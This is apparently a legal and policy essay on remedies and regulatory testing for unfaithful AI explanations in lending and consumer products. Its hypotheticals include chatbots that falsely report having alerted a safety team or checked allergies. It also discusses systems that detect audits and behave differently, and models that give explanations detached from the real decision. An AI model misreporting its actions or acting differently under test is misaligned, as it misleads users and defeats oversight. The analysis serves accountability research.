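If courts treated a company's research on its own models mainly as an admission, companies would have a reason to stop testing. Courts could avoid this by treating a failure to test as at least equally serious. Because the findings are public, other developers and the businesses that use their models also have reason to know that reasoning text can be unfaithful. A rival should not gain an advantage by never checking the reasoning text it shows users. However, a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet proves little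 about a model released in late 2026, and a company should be able to rely on better results from newer tests.

### Routes to a remedy

A person who proves that a rationale was false may still have difficulty recovering money. The available legal claims cover different losses, and some are against the deployer and others against the provider.

| Route | Who usually answers | Losses covered | Main difficulty |
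| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer law | The firm that shows the rationale to the consumer | Varies by country or state | Materiality |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The firm that owed the person a duty of care, usually the deployer | Mainly financial loss | Reliance and loss |
| GDPR, Article 82 | The controller, usually the deployer | Financial loss and distress | Damage caused by the breach |
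| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, usually the provider | Injury and damage to private property or data | No claim for purely financial loss |

Under consumer law, if a shop's website displays a model's reasoning, the shop is the obvious defendant. With Anthropic's newest models, the shop must choose to receive the reasoning text, so it cannot easily claim that it had no control over the display. If a company such as OpenAI offers a chatbot directly to consumers, that company is responsible for the display. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has also required EU countries to give consumers remedies for harm from unfair practices, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Regulators can act without proof of a loss.

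**Negligent misrepresentation.** This claim succeeded in *Moffatt*, and it suits the refused applicant best if they can prove a financial loss. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan as soon as the deduction for a new address expired, but waited another year for a pay rise. If the loan would have replaced 10,000 of credit card debt at 20% interest with debt at 8%, the delay cost them 1,200. The applicant would need evidence that they relied on the chatbot's answer, such as messages or job applications from that year. A software company that had no contact with the applicant would have a good argument that it owed them no duty of care.

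Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss or non-material harm, such as distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an explanation of a procedure that the controller did not apply can be such a breach. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the person must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

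The lender, as controller, avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Blaming an explanation tool that it bought and never tested would probably not be enough. A provider that processes applicants' data on the lender's behalf is liable only if it breached its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the lender's lawful instructions. Article 82 does not apply to a provider that only sold the software and never handled the data.

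The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes purely financial loss, so the applicant could not recover the 1,200 in extra interest. Privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves either. Someone in Brooks's position in the EU could claim for a diagnosed psychological injury, but only if the product fell under the new rules and a defect caused the injury.

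Suppose a medication app displays "I have checked this against your allergies" without having done so, and the user has a serious reaction. The manufacturer might argue that the false sentence is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed dangerous health advice. The user could respond that the app is the product, and that it failed to perform a safety check while reporting that it had. The user's argument seems stronger, though no court has tested it under the new rules.

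Claimants can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and courts can sometimes presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) analysed an earlier draft of these rules along with a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. It argued that the proposals mainly helped claimants find out whether a company had complied with technical standards, and that a fair trial also requires an explanation of the rationale behind the harmful decision. That explanation would have to be faithful, or it could mislead the court just as it could mislead the customer.

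### Claims from strongest to weakest

The following ranking is based mainly on how easily someone could prove that the rationale was false and that it mattered:

1. **A lender blames a factor its model did not use, and the applicant acts on it.** The statement is false on any reasonable measure and concerns an important decision. In US credit law, the lender also had a specific duty to give accurate reasons.
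2. **A chatbot falsely tells a person in distress that it has alerted a safety team.** The provider's own records can prove the statement false. The dispute would be about how much harm it caused.
3. **A shop writes "Why you're seeing this: strongest suction" but ranks products by profit margin.** The shop has hidden a commercial motive. Each customer's loss may be small, so a regulator is more likely to bring the case than an individual.
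4. **A lender's chatbot names a real but minor factor as the reason for a refusal.** The decision is just as important as in the first example, but the lender can argue that another reasonable comparison would have put that factor first.
5. **An accountant skips a check because a reasoning display looked thorough, and the answer is wrong.** The display affected a real choice, but the accountant is not acting as a consumer and a court may expect a professional to check the work.
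6. **A user idly reads an unfaithful text under "Thinking", and the answer is correct.** The label may be misleading, but it probably did not affect anything the user did. A regulator would have a better case if the company had advertised the display as proof of how its model thinks.
7. **A product labels its text "Arguments for this recommendation".** The company has claimed only to offer a justification. It would be liable for false facts in the arguments, but not merely because the system had reached its recommendation in another way.

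## How a regulator could test whether an explanation is faithful

A regulator can test an explanation by changing the facts it cites, running the system again and measuring how much the result changes. A refused applicant usually cannot do this, because the test requires access to the scoring system. European and American authorities can already obtain much of that access, although few of their powers mention explanations. It is less clear how closely an explanation should have to match the system.

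### What authorities can demand

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, which legislation.gov.uk reproduces in *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*, data protection authorities can order a lender to provide any information they need. They can also audit the lender and obtain access to personal data, premises and data processing equipment. Access to equipment arguably includes running the scoring system on altered applications, though Article 58 does not mention this. The same powers apply to processors, which handle personal data on behalf of a controller such as the lender, so they cover a software company that scores applicants for the lender. They do not clearly cover a company that sold the lender its software and never handles the data.

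The AI Act does cover that company if its product is a high-risk system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authorities that enforce the Act can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, by remote access where appropriate. They can also remotely carry out unannounced inspections and obtain product samples under a cover identity, two powers that come from general EU product law. An authority could therefore pose as a loan applicant and collect the explanation an ordinary customer would get. For banks and other regulated lenders, this authority is normally the financial supervisor.

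An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and only if tests based on the provider's data and documents have not been enough. Article 13, on instructions for deployers, is in Section 2, but the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 is not. An authority could therefore demand the code to check what the software company told the lender, but apparently not if it only wants to check what the lender told the applicant. This restriction may not matter much, because an authority can run most of the useful tests without reading the code.

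Article 77 gives a role to bodies that protect fundamental rights. In Austria, their fields include data protection, consumer protection and equal treatment, according to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies request documents through the authority that enforces the Act (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* prints the old and new wording side by side). If the documents do not settle whether someone has broken EU law on fundamental rights, the bodies can ask that authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. A data protection authority could plausibly use this route to test whether a lender's explanation matches its supplier's software, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

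Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises many consumer chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out the Office's new powers. The Office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and keep data, and it can appoint outside auditors. It could probably obtain the raw reasoning text behind a chatbot's displayed summary. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which does not require an ordinary chatbot's reasoning display to be accurate, so a consumer authority investigating a misleading "Thinking" label would have to gather its own evidence.

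The AI Office can also help if a lender's system runs on another company's language model. When a national authority cannot get the information it needs about such a model, the AI Office must enforce access and pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself, through a programming interface or the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

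In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. Under the U.S. Code (2011), it can require documents, physical items, written reports, answers to questions and testimony from anyone who may have information about a deceptive practice. By demanding a report, the FTC could try to make a company run specified tests and submit the results. In November 2023 it made these demands easier for its staff to issue in investigations of AI products, a change that lasts ten years. The FTC has used its powers against large developers, though not over explanations. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

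When the CFPB examined credit card lenders, it built alternative versions of their scoring models, using the same algorithms and variables, to look for versions that discriminated less. Examiners who can rebuild a model can also change one applicant's income and rerun the score. For refusal notices, however, the examiners told auto lenders to validate their own methods.

### Tests for each level of access

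An authority that can see only documents should ask the lender for evidence that the reasons it gives match how its model decides. That evidence should include the comparison group, how the lender chose its test cases, what it counted as a failure and how many cases failed. It should also include the date of the last change to the model, because a test of an earlier version may not apply to the current one. If the lender never tested its explanations, the authority can object to that alone. But documents cannot prove that the lender tested honestly or that it still uses the model it tested.

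An authority that can submit applications can test an explanation by changing one factor at a time. The hypothetical lender's chatbot cited income, so the authority resubmits the application with a typical income of 50 thousand, and the score rises from 590 to 610. It then restores the original income and reduces the number of recent credit applications, which the chatbot did not mention, from three to one. The score rises to 630. This change raised the score twice as much as the change in income, so the chatbot did not give the main reason.

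The authority can also submit near-identical cases to measure two properties that Fresz and colleagues distinguish. An explanation method is consistent if the same input always produces the same explanation, and continuous if a small change in the input produces only a small change in the explanation. If the lender gave one main reason to an applicant who earned 40 thousand and another to an otherwise identical applicant who earned 41 thousand, the authority should look for a fault, though occasionally the reason changes only because two factors were almost tied. Passing this test proves little, since a chatbot that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly consistent.

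An authority that has the lender's records and model can check explanations that real applicants received. It takes a past refusal, reruns it on the version of the model used that day and confirms that the score matches the original. If the hypothetical application no longer scores 590, either the record or the model is wrong. Once the scores match, the authority calculates how much each factor contributed, for example with the Shapley method, and compares the result with the reasons in the notice. The calculation should use a comparison group that the lender chose before the dispute.

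This kind of replay works only if the lender kept the inputs, the model version and the exact words it sent. Fresz and colleagues use the term "constancy" for keeping explanations in a form people can examine later.

To test a language model, which has no list of scored factors to reset, the authority can change a fact the explanation omits and check whether the answer changes, as researchers did in the hint experiments. Suppose a model refuses an applicant, and its explanation cites debts but not the applicant's new address. The model's answers vary by chance, so the authority submits the application 100 times with the new address and 100 times with a long-standing one. The model approves 40 of the first set and 55 of the second. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 29 points, so the address probably matters, but the authority cannot tell how much.

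Smaller effects require many more runs. If the model approved about half the time, an authority would need almost 3,000 runs of each version to reliably detect the 3.7-point effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found. An authority that had the model's raw reasoning text could also check whether the summary left out a factor mentioned there.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The simplest criterion is that resetting the named factor to its typical value must turn the refusal into an approval. This is too strict when several factors together determine the result. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 thousand, four recent credit applications and a new address, and so scores 600 + 60 − 80 − 30 = 550. The credit applications account for 60 of the 130 points that separate this applicant from the typical approved one, more than any other factor. But a typical number of applications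 would raise the score only to 610, which is too low for approval, and no other single change would raise it enough. A lender that correctly named credit applications as the main reason would therefore fail the test.

The same criterion is too lenient for applicants who only just missed the pass mark. Someone with an income of 42 thousand, two recent applications and a new address scores 614. A typical income would raise the score to 630, so the explanation "your income was too low" would meet the criterion, although income is the smallest of the three shortfalls.

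It is better to compare the named factor with the factors the explanation leaves out. The table applies both criteria to four explanations.

| Applicant's score | Reason given | Score after resetting that factor | Refusal becomes approval | Named factor moves the score most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 590 | Income | 610 | No | No |
| 590 | Credit applications | 630 | Yes | Yes |
| 550 | Credit applications | 610 | No | Yes |
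| 614 | Income | 630 | Yes | No |

If a notice gives several reasons, each should affect the score more than any factor the notice omits. For the 550-point applicant, a notice listing credit applications and income would pass, because those factors are worth 60 and 40 points and the omitted address is worth 30. A notice listing income and address would fail, because it omits credit applications, which are worth more than either.

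The rule should also allow for near ties, for example by accepting a reason that moves the score at least three-quarters as far as the strongest omitted factor. For the original applicant, it would then accept the new address (30 points against 40) but still reject income (20 points).

Some factors matter only in combination, so the authority may have to reset related factors together. Competent methods can also produce different rankings of the factors, as they did for the experts in *Trivago*. An authority should therefore publish its criterion before it tests anyone, so that neither side can choose a method after seeing the results.

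### A sample of 300 refusals

Suppose the authority draws 300 refusals at random from the lender's records. It should draw them itself, because the lender might pick its best cases. For each refusal, the authority resets the named reason to its typical value, reruns the case and compares the change in score with the changes from resetting the unnamed factors. If 24 explanations fail the chosen criterion, the failure rate in the sample is 8%.

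The rate among all the lender's refusals could be higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the failure rate in the sample, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.08 and n = 300, the result is 0.085 ± 0.031, or about 5.4% to 11.6%. If the lender refuses 40,000 people a year, it probably gives between 2,200 and 4,600 of them a reason that fails the criterion.

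If none of the 300 explanations failed, the authority could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 cases with no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

Small samples are much less informative. A random sample of 25 explanations with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of 11%. According to Richard de la Tour, the Vienna court's expert wanted 25 comparable profiles for a different purpose, to check a calculation rule.

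The precision depends mainly on the size of the sample, so 300 cases are about as informative for a lender with a million refusals as for one with 10,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases, so a sample of 1,200 refusals with the same 8% failure rate would give an interval of 6.6% to 9.7%.

The authority should also check whether the failures are concentrated among particular reasons. Suppose that 20 of the 300 notices gave length of residence as the reason, and that these accounted for 15 of the 24 failures. The lender's explanations would then be fairly reliable overall but wrong three times out of four when they gave that reason, which a single overall rate would not show.

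### What an outsider can miss

A customer cannot tell from a single explanation that it is false. Theoretical work suggests that customers who pool the explanations they receive will often fail to expose false ones too.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees a random sample of decisions and explanations but not the model. It treats each explanation as a simple rule meant to hold for similar cases. For example, the lender might claim it refuses people who have a new address and earn under 45 thousand. The auditor can test this rule only on other people in the sample whom it covers. If one of them earned 44 thousand, had one recent credit application and was approved with a score of 638, the rule would be false. But if the rule covers one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one such person.

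Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each rule covers. With many variables, that share can be extremely small. In an artificial example, a simple linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most one case in 3^(d − 1), where d is the number of variables. With 20 variables, that is less than one case in a billion. They conclude that groups of customers will never be able to guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

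This is a strong argument against leaving the checking to customers, but it does not rule out testing by a regulator. The proof does not cover Shapley methods, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations can be audited when records contain few variables. The auditor in their proof also cannot choose which cases to see, while a regulator that can submit altered applications can create as many similar cases as it needs.

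Even a regulator with access may get misleading results if the system behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software ran the emissions controls fully only when it detected an official test. A lender could send suspected test applications to a more careful explanation tool, and a language model might recognise that an application looks artificial. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could also use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change its model after an audit.

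Live records help because they contain explanations that the lender sent to real applicants before anyone selected them for a test. The lender could still alter its records, so the authority should secure copies early and compare some of them with the letters or screenshots that applicants kept.

### Cryptographic proof of where an explanation came from

Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for companies that want to keep their models secret. A lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the applicant an explanation and a "zero-knowledge proof". The applicant's software can use this proof to confirm, without access to those numbers, that the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. If the lender used a different model, its proofs would not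 match the commitment.

The explanation comes from a version of LIME, which uses random variations of the application. A dishonest lender could repeat the process until it got a convenient explanation. ExpProof prevents this by generating the variations from two random numbers, one that the lender fixed in advance and one that the applicant's software supplies.

With standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Yadav and colleagues used a powerful server but very small models, such as neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and data with 14 to 23 variables. Some of the auto lenders that the CFPB examined used more than a thousand variables, so these times are not a reliable guide to how long proofs would take for a large lender's model, let alone a language model.

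ExpProof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME identified the real reasons. In the FinRegLab study, LIME's reasons for complex models were barely better than random ones, yet a lender could have attached a valid proof to every LIME explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. The proof also does not cover a chatbot's rewording of the explanation or a loan officer's decision to override the model.

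The method would be more useful alongside a regulator's own tests. The regulator could test the committed model once, and later proofs would show that the lender was still using that model to produce its explanations, so the regulator could detect a substitution without repeating the whole investigation.

### What technical standards offer

No technical standard yet appears to give regulators a ready-made test with a pass mark. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues set out an "explanation accuracy" principle for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It describes fidelity well, but it is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate.

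In 2024, Fresz and colleagues hoped that ISO/IEC TS 6254, then a draft, would clarify how transparent the AI Act requires a system to be. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published it in 2025 as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It covers objectives and approaches for making AI systems explainable. Fresz and colleagues chose not to propose specific validation requirements because tests of explanations can contradict each other.

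The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Those requirements now start to apply in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The standards mainly concern how providers design and document high-risk systems, so a finished standard might help show that the software company gave the lender correct instructions, but would not settle whether the lender told the applicant the truth.

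### Who should set the pass mark

Someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and the choice can change the result of a test. With 24 failures in 300 cases, the confidence interval for the lender's failure rate runs from 5.4% to 11.6%. The lender would clearly exceed a 5% limit, but the result would be uncertain under a 10% limit. The rule would have to specify whether the authority must prove that the lender is over the limit or the lender must prove that it is under. The second option seems fairer, since the lender chose the system and can test more cases.

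Lenders should not set the limit, because they could choose one that suits their software. Standards committees have the technical knowledge, but many of their members work for companies that the standard would affect. Courts can judge individual explanations but are poorly suited to choosing a general failure rate. A regulator that consults the public and publishes its reasons seems the best choice. It could set a stricter limit for loan refusals than for product recommendations.

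The limit should apply to the lender's method and not excuse individual errors, since US credit law generally requires accurate reasons in each notice.

The computing needed for testing usually costs little. A simple scoring system can rerun 300 cases in seconds. Testing a language model on two versions of each of 300 cases, with 20 runs per version, would take 12,000 runs, which most firms could still manage. Staff and record-keeping are likely to cost more. A small lender may have nobody who can design such a test, and if it rents its software, it may not have access to the model.

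Regulators already adjust some demands to a firm's size. The CFPB's examiners called for testing "commensurate with the entity's size and risk profile", but they meant testing for discrimination, not for the accuracy of reasons. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also simplify documentation for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Simpler documentation saves those firms money but may leave an authority with less evidence to inspect.

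The software supplier could do much of the work by testing its explanation method once and giving the results to every lender that uses it. Each lender would then have to check only its own settings and the wording of its notices. A lender with 60 refusals a year could check all of them, which would remove any sampling error. A lender that could not get test results from its supplier could switch to a formula simple enough to check by hand. Allowing small lenders a higher failure rate would be harder to justify, because a false reason misleads an applicant just as much when it comes from a small firm.
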